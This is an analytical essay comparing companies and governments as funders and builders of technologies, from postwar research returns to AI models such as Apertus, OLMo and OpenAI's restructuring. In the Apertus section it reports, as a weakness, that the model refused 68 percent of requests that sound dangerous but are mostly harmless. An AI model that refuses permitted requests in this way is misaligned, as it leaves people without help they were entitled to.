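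They found 257 large changes in these agencies' research funding between 1947 and 2019, counting increases of at least 5 percent and cuts of at least 2.5 percent after inflation. They read budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to find the reasons. They judged that 46 were responses to short-term economic conditions, such as the extra money for medical research in the 2009 stimulus, and left these out of their main estimates. They kept changes with other motives, such as the response to Sputnik and President Nixon's "war on cancer".

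They then estimated what happened to the economy over the next 15 years, allowing for earlier trends in productivity, private research, share prices and expected military spending. Productivity hardly changed for several years after an increase in nondefence research funding. The numbers of new science doctorates and valuable patents began to rise after about seven years, and the gains in business productivity became clear after about eight. One would expect this order if the research caused the gains.

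Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that adding 1 percent to the stock of government-funded research eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2 percent. Some of that gain came from schools, roads and other public works, because state and local governments also built more of them. Without that part, the gain was about 0.11 percent. The stock of research was worth about 6 percent of national income, so adding 1 percent to it cost 0.06 percent of a year's income and returned 0.11 percent every year, an annual return of roughly 180 percent. Their reliable estimates range from 140 to 210 percent, before subtracting about 16 percentage points for research that becomes out of date. They attribute about one-fifth of the growth in American business productivity since the Second World War to government-funded nondefence research.

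There is some reason to doubt such a high return. The data contain only one space race, and NASA's budget accounts for many of the largest funding changes. When NASA is excluded, the estimated return is similar but much less certain. The underlying effect on productivity is only marginally significant if the late 1950s and early 1960s are left out. The estimates are also averages over more than 70 years, so returns could be different today.

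Of each extra dollar for nondefence research, at most 30 cents paid for work in the government's own laboratories. The rest went to companies, universities and government-financed research centres. The study is therefore strong evidence that the government is good at funding research, but much weaker evidence that it is good at doing the research itself. Companies deserve some of the credit for the high returns, though the estimates do not show how much.

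Fieldhouse and Mertens could not determine whether defence research raises productivity. Their estimates of its effect range from negative to larger than that of nondefence research, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. Secrecy may keep other companies from using the research. About two-thirds of each extra defence dollar also went to developing particular products, from which outsiders probably learn less than from basic research. Another possibility is that the benefits take longer than 15 years to appear. The estimates neither confirm nor refute Ruttan's account of defence spending, because even a few technologies as important as the computer might be hard to detect in national statistics.

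### Wartime contracts and the moon race

Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen reached a more favourable conclusion about defence research. They compared industries across OECD countries and found that when defence needs led a government to fund 10 percent more research in an industry, companies there increased their own research by 5 to 6 percent. Productivity in those industries also grew faster.

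The two studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. An industry that receives defence contracts can hire engineers away from other industries, which then do less research. A comparison between industries may miss that loss, but a national estimate should include it. Timing could also matter, because Fieldhouse and Mertens found that company research rose for about five years after an increase in defence money, then fell below where it would otherwise have been. A study of shorter-term effects could miss the later fall.

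During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development paid universities and companies to work on radar, penicillin and many other projects. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that places with more of these contracts became centres of invention and high-technology employment, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. This makes it more plausible that 15 years is too short to judge defence research. However, much of the wartime money went to places that already had strong universities and laboratories, and some of their growth may have come at the expense of other places.

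Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied the moon race, using American intelligence about Soviet space technology to identify which industries would receive more money for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. Manufacturing output grew in the places where NASA's contractors did research in those fields. But the gains were about as large as those other studies have found from ordinary government spending, such as building roads. This is an important reason for caution about the returns of 140 to 210 percent, because NASA accounts for so much of the spending behind them. The finding doesn't directly contradict those estimates, since Kantor and Whalley looked mainly at space-related industries, and other industries may have benefited most.

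Arnaud Dyèvre used another method, linking listed companies to the patents they relied on. He found that spillovers from publicly funded research were two to three times as large as those from private research. Patents from public research cited science more often and were more likely to open new fields, and small companies in particular used them. He attributes about a third of the postwar slowdown in American productivity growth to the decline in public research spending, while Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute a fifth to a quarter of it. The similar results from such different methods make the estimates more credible, although both methods depend on assumptions about how research turns into growth.

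### Why a higher return does not mean a better institution

| Estimate | Research | Yearly social return |
|---|---|---|
| Lucking and colleagues | American companies on the stock market | 58 percent |
| Jones and Summers | All American research, public and private | 67 percent before corrections |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Nondefence research with government money | 140 to 210 percent |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Defence research | No clear result |

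The last two rows of the table describe who paid for the research, and companies did much of that work. The roughly threefold difference in the table therefore does not show that the state is three times as good at research as companies are. The kinds of research differ as well. On average, 34 cents of each federal nondefence research dollar goes to basic research, compared with 6 cents of each private one. If basic research has larger spillovers, a company that did more of it might also have a higher social return, though its shareholders might not benefit.

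In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) check whether the different estimates are consistent. They start from Jones and Summers's 67 percent return for all research. If nondefence public research returned 171 percent and defence research returned zero, private research must have returned about 56 percent, which is close to the estimates from company data. But if defence research returned 50 percent, the figure for private research falls to about 35 percent. The ranges are wide enough that Fieldhouse and Mertens describe their high estimates as broadly in line with earlier ones for private or total research.

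These studies mostly estimate the return on a little more money, so even a reliable difference would not show which institution has done better overall. Suppose companies spend $400 billion on research that is worth $2,000 billion to society, or $5 for each dollar. They have already funded their best projects, so another dollar would bring only $2. The government spends $50 billion on research worth $150 billion, or $3 for each dollar, and another dollar would also bring $3. The next dollar should go to government-funded research, even though companies have done better on average and contributed far more in total. A high return on extra public money may mean only that the government has been spending too little.

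Jones and Summers show that an extra dollar of research spending can be worth much less than the average dollar. Under their least favourable assumptions, doubling research would raise the output of new ideas by only 17 percent, and an extra dollar would be worth $3.70, compared with an average of about $13. Under other assumptions, the two values are almost equal.

The returns on public and private funding also depend on each other. A public discovery about materials may be worth little until a company makes a battery from it, and the company might never have started without the discovery. If either lost its funding, the other's return would probably fall. Dividing credit for the battery between them is therefore somewhat arbitrary, but it's still possible to ask which needs more money.

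### What productivity figures leave out

A mill that makes more cloth with the same labour and equipment raises measured productivity, even if its smoke kills people downwind. Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon estimated the damage from industrial coal in England and Wales in the 1850s by inferring each district's coal use from its industries and comparing it with deaths. Where coal use was one standard deviation above average, infant deaths were 6 to 8 percent higher. By their estimate, industrial coal explains about a third of the difference in death rates between towns and the countryside. Including these deaths would reduce estimates of steam power's contribution to the economy, although households also burned a lot of coal in open fires.

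Leaded petrol is a clearer case of companies choosing a harmful technology. In 1921, engineers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, which made more powerful and efficient designs possible. They knew that alcohol also worked, but the company could not expect to control its market with a patent. Several workers who made the lead additive died of lead poisoning in 1924. Sales resumed two years later after the American government found no reason to ban it, and the industry paid for most of the research on its safety for the next four decades.

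Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben (2022) estimated that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. The figure is uncertain because they had to infer children's exposure in the early decades from petrol sales. The gains from better engines appeared in national productivity figures straight away, while the harm to children could appear only decades later, if those children became less productive workers. Nobody would then have traced the loss back to petrol.

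In a 2011 study, Nordhaus, Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn found that air pollution from America's coal-fired power stations caused damage worth between 0.8 and 5.6 times what the stations added to national income. Subtracting such damage from an innovation's benefits would raise the estimated share that the innovator keeps. If pollution cancelled half of an innovation's $1,430 in benefits, the innovator's $26 would be 3.6 percent of what was left instead of 1.8 percent.

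Leaving out health can also make technology look less valuable than it is. American life expectancy rose from 47 years in 1900 to 78.5 in 2018, but national income includes hardly any of the value of those extra years. Jones and Summers estimate that counting them could raise the return on research by a fifth or more than double it, depending on how people value longer life. Companies developed many of the drugs that helped, but public health programmes such as clean water supplies and anti-smoking campaigns also saved many lives. Similarly, a power station's measured productivity falls when it installs equipment to clean its smoke, because the statistics include the equipment's cost but not the cleaner air.

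### Wages in early industrial Britain

Averages also hide who gained. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Profits took a growing share of national income. Someone who started work in a cotton mill in 1800 could have spent a whole career there with little rise in living standards. Between 1840 and 1900, wages rose faster than output per worker.

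Nordhaus's result does not rule this out. He measured the extra profits from innovation in a much later economy, whereas factory owners in 1800 could also earn ordinary returns on a growing stock of machines. His method separates innovators' profits from everyone else's gains, but it does not show how those gains were divided among groups such as mill workers and landlords.

Historians disagree about how long wages stagnated, and Gregory Clark's estimates are more optimistic than Allen's. It is also hard to say what would have happened without the new machines. England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, and Britain was at war with France for much of the first half of that period, so wages might have fallen if industry had not created jobs. Handloom weavers' earnings nevertheless collapsed as power looms took over their work.

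### Rules and bargaining power

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in *Power and Progress* (2023), argue that ordinary people don't benefit automatically from higher productivity. In their account, wages rise when a technology makes workers more useful, for example by creating new tasks for them, and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. A machine that only replaces workers can raise profits without raising wages.

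Their most disturbing example is the cotton gin. It made American cotton far more profitable, so planters forced enslaved people to move to new plantations across the South. The enslaved population rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. Productivity rose, but the people who grew the cotton could not bargain or leave. A private inventor made the machine and private planters used it, but governments made the laws that let planters own people.

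Acemoglu and Johnson explain the later rise in British wages partly by new work in railways and other industries and partly by political change. From 1799 to 1824, Parliament banned workers from combining to raise wages. Later laws limited working hours, gave more men the vote and protected trade unions. Allen instead thinks the economy initially had too little capital to employ everyone productively, and that wages rose once factory owners had invested enough of their profits.

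The dates partly support Allen. Wages began to grow faster in the 1840s, but most working men could not vote until 1867 or later, and unions had little legal protection before 1871. But growth alone would not have limited children's hours in factories or stopped owners from polluting other people's air and water with smoke and sewage. Those changes needed laws, which many factory owners opposed. Some of the social gains credited to companies therefore also depended on governments and unions that restrained those companies.

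That is a good argument for rules, but much less clearly one for public ownership. Soviet planners diverted rivers to irrigate cotton from the 1960s, and the Aral Sea shrank to about a tenth of its former area, leaving salt and farm chemicals to blow over nearby towns. East Germany's state power stations burned so much brown coal that the country had some of the worst sulphur pollution in Europe. Britain had already nationalised its coal mines and most of its power stations when smog killed at least 4,000 people in London in 1952. Algeria, where a state company owned the refineries, was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021.

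Acemoglu and Johnson's argument can also explain these cases, because people near the Aral Sea had even less power over Soviet planners than English mill workers had over their employers. But the cases weaken any comparison that blames companies for pollution and leaves out the pollution from state industries. It would be equally unfair to judge all public ownership by dictatorships, which also banned independent unions and newspapers.

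David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016) made a fairer comparison, between public and private power stations, hospitals and water utilities in the United States that are subject to the same federal environmental laws. The public ones broke those laws more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. Konisky and Teodoro suggest that this is partly because a city can fight a penalty politically, and because its officials would have to raise taxes or charges to pay for cleaner equipment. Private companies can lobby too, but a regulator that fines them isn't punishing another part of government.

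## Companies, universities and governments as builders of AI

AI began much as the computer did, with public money paying for most of the early research and companies taking over as the work grew expensive. But companies also made some of the important inventions, and a few public and nonprofit laboratories still train their own models. Researchers can run the same tests on those models and the companies' models, which nobody could do with electric light or the internet.

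### Where the ingredients came from

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters. The American navy paid for one of the first, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, all at American universities, popularised backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error and so how to change it. Most computer scientists later lost interest in neural networks, because other methods worked better on the computers of the time. Canada kept funding the research, and from 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, supported a small group that Hinton led from the University of Toronto.

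Bell Labs paid for some of this work too. Yann LeCun and his colleagues there built a neural network that could read handwritten numbers, and by the late 1990s banks were using it to read more than a tenth of American cheques.

Networks also need examples to learn from. At Princeton and then Stanford, Fei-Fei Li's group collected about 14 million photographs from the web and hired workers through an Amazon website to label them. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, trained a network called AlexNet on 1.2 million of these images. It misidentified 15.3 percent of the pictures in a yearly competition, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. They trained it in about a week on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. Nvidia had spent years developing software that let scientists use such cards for other calculations, when few customers wanted it. Ian Buck,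 who led that work, had written a forerunner as a doctoral student at Stanford, partly with DARPA funding.

The most important invention since then, the Transformer, came from a company. Eight researchers working at Google published the design in 2017, and today's language models are built on it. Earlier networks read a text one word at a time, while a Transformer processes all the words together, so it can make full use of many chips at once. It relies on "attention", a calculation of how much each word should influence the reading of every other word. Researchers at the University of Montreal had introduced attention for translation in 2014. Google first tested the Transformer on translation too, with training texts that included the proceedings of the European Parliament. Because Google published the design, OpenAI, then a nonprofit, could use it for the first GPT model in 2018.

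The broad claim that companies are the best builders of general-purpose technologies does not hold for AI's early history. But companies do more than sell what universities invent. Google funded the Transformer with advertising profits, without knowing what it would be good for.

### Two state programmes of the 1980s

Governments have also tried to build AI through planned projects. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Its goal was to build a computer within ten years that could understand ordinary language and use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored facts. The government spent about $400 million, and electronics companies lent researchers and built the machines. The project produced working computers with up to 512 processors and a programming language for them, and the ministry gave the software away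 in 1992. But ordinary computers had improved so quickly that almost nobody needed the special ones, and the machines were still far from understanding ordinary language.

Fear of the Japanese project helped DARPA win money from Congress for its own programme, Strategic Computing, which began in 1983 and cost about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised the armed forces a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle could eventually follow a road slowly, but shadows caused it to make errors, and DARPA dropped it in the late 1980s. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman judge that the programme never came close to the machine intelligence it had promised, though it did advance computers with many processors. Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University also used some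 of the programme's money to train a small neural network that could steer a van by 1989.

Companies made the same mistake in the same decade. Many bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules supplied by human specialists, and firms such as Symbolics sold expensive computers designed to run them. The market for these computers collapsed after 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could run the same kind of software. The two state programmes are therefore weak evidence that governments choose worse than companies do. Companies could change course faster, though. Symbolics lost its customers within a few years, while Japan followed its plan for the full ten years.

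The public money that mattered most for today's AI came from Canada. It gave Hinton's group relatively small sums and let the members choose their own problems, much as ARPA had done with the researchers who built its network.

### How rising costs moved the frontier to companies

Until about 2014, universities released most of the significant AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (91.6 percent), companies and universities together produced five, and universities alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, based on technical advances, historical importance or high citation counts. The list is therefore incomplete, and a company that releases many models in a year can dominate it, but universities wouldn't come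 out ahead under any reasonable way of counting.

Companies have overtaken universities in building large AI models mainly because of the cost of training. The 2024 AI Index estimated that the computing for the original Transformer cost about $900, compared with $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A university department could cover the first cost from its equipment budget but could not afford the others. A company could raise the money from investors, sell access to the resulting model and spend the revenue on the next one. It could also offer researchers far higher salaries and more chips. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that about 70 percent of new American PhDs in AI went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004.

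Companies now own most of the hardware as well. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, working with Epoch AI, studied 500 AI supercomputers in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and found that companies' share of the machines' combined computing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The sample covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, but it probably doesn't exaggerate companies' lead, since public laboratories usually announce their machines and companies often keep theirs secret. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and now equals that of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

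High costs shut out universities, but governments could have afforded them. Gemini Ultra's computing bill was less than a tenth of what Britain and France spent on Concorde, even before adjusting for inflation. No government tried to train a model on that scale in 2023. The 91.6 percent therefore shows who did the work, but not that companies outcompeted public builders.

Counting AI models by the type of institution that built them leaves out some of the funders, because a company's model counts as the company's even if the state paid for part of the work. Quartz reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in the year covered by the AI Index, compared with $12.4 billion in China. But Chinese government funds have also put an estimated $184 billion into the country's AI firms since 2000.

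### What Switzerland built with public money

Switzerland is a rare case where public institutions both fund and train large language models. Its two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop the Apertus models with the national supercomputing centre. They released the first version in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameter models. Both are fully open, including the training data and code.

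Their resources are small compared with those of companies. The wider research programme behind Apertus started in December 2023 with more than 10 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), and also has 20 million Swiss francs from the federal institutes' budget, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. The main training run for the larger model took about 6 million GPU-hours, as Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus*. At $2 to $3 an hour, a common rental price that year, this would have cost $12 million to $18 million. The run used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 chips in Alps, the national supercomputer. Alps, which climate scientists and physicists also need, has less than 0.1% of the world's AI computing capacity.

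xAI, Elon Musk's company, had released Grok 4 two months before Apertus. By Epoch AI's estimate, training it took roughly 75 times as much computation. It would be astonishing if Apertus had matched it. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*.

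Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. It can interpret images and speech, reason step by step before answering, and accept inputs four times as long. Its developers made it by training the existing models further. The whole project was allocated 9 million GPU-hours, of which the main training runs used about 2 million. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares its test scores with those of open-weight models and other fully open ones. The table gives scores in percent with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

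| Model | Builder | Following instructions | Competition mathematics | Programming | Knowledge of Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | Meta | 90.2 | 75.0 | 85.0 | 74.2 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B (2025) | Swiss public institutions | 65.1 | 34.4 | 46.6 | 67.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (2025) | Allen Institute, a nonprofit | 86.7 | 79.6 | 86.9 | 61.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | Google | 90.9 | 96.4 | 92.0 | 77.8 |
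| Apertus 1.5 70B (2026) | Swiss public institutions | 87.8 | 64.0 | 70.3 | 69.8 |

Apertus improved a great deal in less than a year, but Google's model from the same year beats it on all four tests with less than half as many parameters.

Computing power can't explain the whole gap. Llama 3.3 has the same number of parameters as the larger Apertus models and was trained on about as much text as version 1.0. Meta reports that training it took about 7 million GPU-hours, only slightly more than Apertus 1.0 took. Yet Llama 3.3 came out nine months earlier and scored more than twice as high in mathematics.

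Training data may account for part of the difference. Apertus's developers used only openly available texts and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including pages copied before the owners opted out. Court documents show that Meta downloaded pirated books to train its models. If such books made Llama better, some of Meta's advantage came at the expense of writers it didn't pay, which is close to Sanders's complaint about AI companies. But stricter rules cannot be the main reason for Apertus's weak mathematics, because version 1.5 nearly doubled the score under the same rules. Experience probably mattered more. Meta had trained several generations of models and had a much larger one to help teach the smaller ones, while the Swiss team was training a model of this size for the first time.

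The larger Apertus 1.5 model also did poorly on short factual questions, answering 23 percent correctly and 60 percent falsely, slightly worse than its predecessor. It refused 68 percent of a set of requests that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless. Its developers didn't design it for multi-step tasks, such as comparing flights and booking one, which companies now regard as one of the main uses of AI.

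### Who uses Apertus

People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by its first anniversary, but downloads are a poor measure of use because one person can download a model many times or never use it. Its community manager knew of at least 70 organisations running it and more than a hundred adapted versions, including one for South-East Asian languages from a research programme in Singapore. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate official documents, some of them about migrants, without sending them to an outside company. Liip, a Zurich firm, tested it for answering citizens' questions but had not yet used it for any client because its answers too often went beyond what the sources supported.

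The Ticino case comes closest to what the developers want. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the aim is to give organisations a transparent model they can build on, not to compete with companies' best models. By that standard Apertus has had some clear successes. Xu and colleagues asked bilingual readers to rate translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. They gave the smaller Apertus 1.5 model 77 percent and a model of the same size from the French company Mistral 0 percent. Only a few tens of thousands of people speak Romansh, so a company has little to gain from serving them. However, Ibrahim reports in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (2025) that the first version of Apertus reproduced the biases of large commercial systems despite its openness.

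Apertus is weakest in deployment, where companies have usually done best. Public AI, which offers the model to the public outside Switzerland, set aside 115,000 GPU-hours for the launch, enough to run about 13 chips for a year (Public AI, *With love, from Switzerland*, 2025). OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. OpenAI earns revenue from those users and learns from their reactions what to fix. The Swiss team has only recently begun to get similar feedback. In September 2026 it announced that Proton, a Swiss company with its own AI assistant, would pass on feedback that users volunteer (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026).

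### OLMo and the companies' open models

The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, shows how much a small budget can achieve. It released the fully open OLMo 3 in November 2025 and an improved version, OLMo 3.1, a month later. The institute says training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes salaries and failed experiments. For comparison, Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at about $490 million.

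Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 matched Grok 4 on several tests with almost 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to careful selection of the training data alone. That explanation omits how much the Allen Institute for AI, which built OLMo, learned from companies. The institute trained OLMo to reason partly on worked answers from models released by two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had already paid to find out how to produce such answers. A model that starts from other models' results will look cheap compared with the ones that came first, just as a generic drug costs less to develop than the original.

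OLMo was also behind the best company models of the time. With reasoning switched on, it scored 79 percent on a 2025 mathematics examination for talented American school students, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the same month as OLMo 3.1, scored 100 percent. Seven months later, and after far more computation, the larger Apertus 1.5 model scored only 22 percent on the same examination. K2 Think V2, from a university funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, scored 75 percent. The range of scores among these public and nonprofit builders is wider than the gap between OLMo and GPT-5.2, so the type of institution explains only part of how good a model is.

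The Allen Institute has government and corporate support as well as donations. In 2025 the National Science Foundation promised it $75 million for open models over five years, and Nvidia promised $77 million in money and equipment. Nvidia has a commercial reason to help, because people who run open models need chips.

Companies also make most of the leading open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron. They publish them for reasons much like those of the Cornish mines and the Bessemer steelmakers. A free model can attract customers to a company's cloud services or weaken a rival that charges for its own. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them, but the company doesn't have to release its next model. Mark Zuckerberg, who had promoted open models more than any other head of a large company, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be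 careful about what it chose to open-source. Few of these companies release everything needed to reproduce their models, and only four of the 95 notable models of 2025 came with open-source training code.

### OpenAI's search for capital

OpenAI tried to reach the frontier of AI as a nonprofit. When Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in December 2015, they announced pledges of $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations. It built the first GPT model in 2018 with that money. In March 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit's control, saying it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing. The company capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and more than $10 billion later.

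In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not have kept the laboratory running without its staff and funding.

In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its structure by the end of the year. That October, OpenAI turned its company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The change removed the limits on profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, worth around $130 billion at the time, and kept the right to appoint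 and dismiss the company's directors.

Critics had stopped an earlier plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. *Not For Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from former employees, law professors and others, including Hinton, argued that this control legally bound OpenAI to its mission of benefiting humanity. Many critics think the final arrangement still gave too much away. If the company one day makes $1 trillion for its owners beyond the old limits, the nonprofit would get $260 billion from its 26 percent of the shares, when it would once have received the full amount. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting its public purpose, and most shareholders have little reason to. The foundation's board and the company's board also have almost the same members, so it is hard to imagine one overruling the other.

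OpenAI's defenders answer that the foundation is now one of the richest charities in the world, and that a nonprofit without a leading laboratory would have had little influence, however pure its mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also set conditions before allowing the change, including that the company's directors consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

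OpenAI's history is strong evidence that donations can't pay for models at the frontier. It also suggests that a nonprofit that raises the money from investors will come under pressure to give them more of the profits and control. It is much weaker evidence about public funding, since no government has offered a nonprofit laboratory tens of billions of dollars. Proposals for an international AI project would have governments provide funding on that scale.

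### A fairer race: forecasting hurricanes

Weather forecasting allows a closer comparison, because companies and public agencies do the same task and their forecasts can soon be checked against the actual weather. For traditional forecasts, supercomputers solve physical equations for millions of points in the atmosphere. An AI model instead learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, and can then produce a forecast in minutes.

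Google DeepMind has the strongest results in hurricane forecasting. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), its model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and the US National Hurricane Center counts it among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to September 6. He found it better at predicting where storms would go, by up to 30 percent five days ahead, and about as good at predicting their strength. The comparison covers few storms, so the size of the lead may change. But the lead is more impressive because the official forecasters could see the model's predictions when they wrote their own.

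The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which European governments fund, has also run an AI model every day since February 2025. It reported gains of up to 20 percent over traditional models on some measures, including the paths of tropical storms. That figure isn't comparable with Lowry's 30 percent, because the centre and Lowry used different storms and compared the models with different forecasts. DeepMind's model has an advantage in predicting a hurricane's strength. The European model divides the world into squares about 30 kilometres wide, which blurs the small, violent core of a storm, while DeepMind also trained its model on records of individual storms. The centre learned from successful designs that DeepMind and other companies had published before it built its first version.

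DeepMind in turn depended on the European centre. It trained its models on the centre's reconstruction of the world's past weather, which combines decades of measurements from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations. Records of nearly 5,000 cyclones came from an American government agency's archive. Every new forecast also starts from the latest public observations. Governments spent many billions of dollars collecting this data and let anyone use it. Landsat's experience with private owners makes it doubtful that a company would have gathered the same data and shared it with competitors.

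In this case, a company developed the best model, using data that only public institutions had been willing to collect. The Hurricane Center still issues the forecasts and warnings people use to decide whether to leave their homes.

### How much society has gained so far

Better hurricane forecasts have obvious social value. For most other uses of AI, a high test score or a large number of users is only the first step towards social value.

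Research on programmers shows that AI can increase coding much more than it increases releases of finished software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Each developer's proposed code changes did double, and the company did not have to reverse a larger share of them. But MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and releases of finished software by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it, and AI had sped up those steps much less.

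National figures don't yet show a clear jump in productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to its average since the 1940s. The economy as a whole grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent that quarter, but Axios attributed the latest upward revision partly to investment in AI, such as building data centres, spending that has yet to pay off.

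These figures do not show that AI has failed, since factories took forty years to make good use of electric motors and ChatGPT is only four years old. The statistics also miss some gains, because national income hardly changes when a free chatbot helps someone write a letter or understand a diagnosis. But the claim that companies have already turned AI into large gains for society rests mostly on forecasts. It is also uncertain who would receive the gains. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of America's gross domestic income in the third quarter, and the International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. AI is only one possible cause, since workers' share had been falling for decades.

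Mathematicians have also questioned what companies choose to pursue. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published in September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. For mathematicians, solving such a problem has mainly been a sign that people understand something new, and an AI model may produce a proof without giving people that understanding. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's theory would predict something like this, because a company can easily advertise a solved problem but gets very little credit for helping people understand it.

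A correct proof is still valuable, and anyone can study one that a company has published. Mathematicians also have their own careers and prestige at stake. A state laboratory might have pursued the same famous problems for national prestige, which also motivated governments in the space race. A university is more likely to pay people to spend years explaining an existing proof, although it also rewards being first to a famous result.

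## What a fair comparison would need, and what each alternative would have to show

No government has matched the companies' spending on a leading AI model, so people compare builders using history instead. They often count the technologies that each kind of institution led, but these counts are weak evidence of which kind is best at building them.

### Counting technologies

In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar list 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Suppose, for illustration, that a historian decides companies led 15 of them and states led 9. If companies and states had been equally likely to lead each technology, companies would still have led 15 or more about 15 percent of the time. The chance of companies leading at least that many by luck falls below 5 percent only if the count is 17 or higher.

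Now suppose companies made 150 attempts and states made 30. Companies succeeded 10 percent of the time and states 30 percent, so the ranking reverses. Even chances are also the wrong starting point, because companies made five-sixths of the attempts. If both were equally good, companies should have led about 20 of the 24. The chance of states leading nine or more would then be below 1 percent, so the same count is now strong evidence for states.

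Costs can reverse the ranking again. If a company's attempt typically cost $10 million and a state's cost $100 million, companies spent $100 million per success and states spent about $333 million. It is also unclear what counts as an attempt. Nearly all the American car makers of 1909 failed. On Hayek's view, those failures helped the industry find out which cars people wanted, so it would be odd to count them all against private enterprise. Cost per success is a better measure here than a success rate, because it includes the money the failed firms lost without counting each firm as a separate failure.

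Even with perfect records of cost and failure, a historian would have to divide the credit between companies and states. If governments paid to develop six of the companies' 15 technologies, crediting the funder would give companies 9 and states 15. The cases also depend on each other. The internet needed computers, and the American military budget helped pay for both. Suppose the 24 technologies form eight groups of three, each led by one kind of institution. Companies would then lead five groups and states three, but flipping a coin for each group would give companies five or more about 36 percent of the time.

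Ten of the 24 technologies, including bronze and writing, are older than the steam engine and come from societies that had nothing like a modern corporation or research agency. That leaves 14 for the comparison, and companies would have to lead at least 11 of them before luck became an unlikely explanation.

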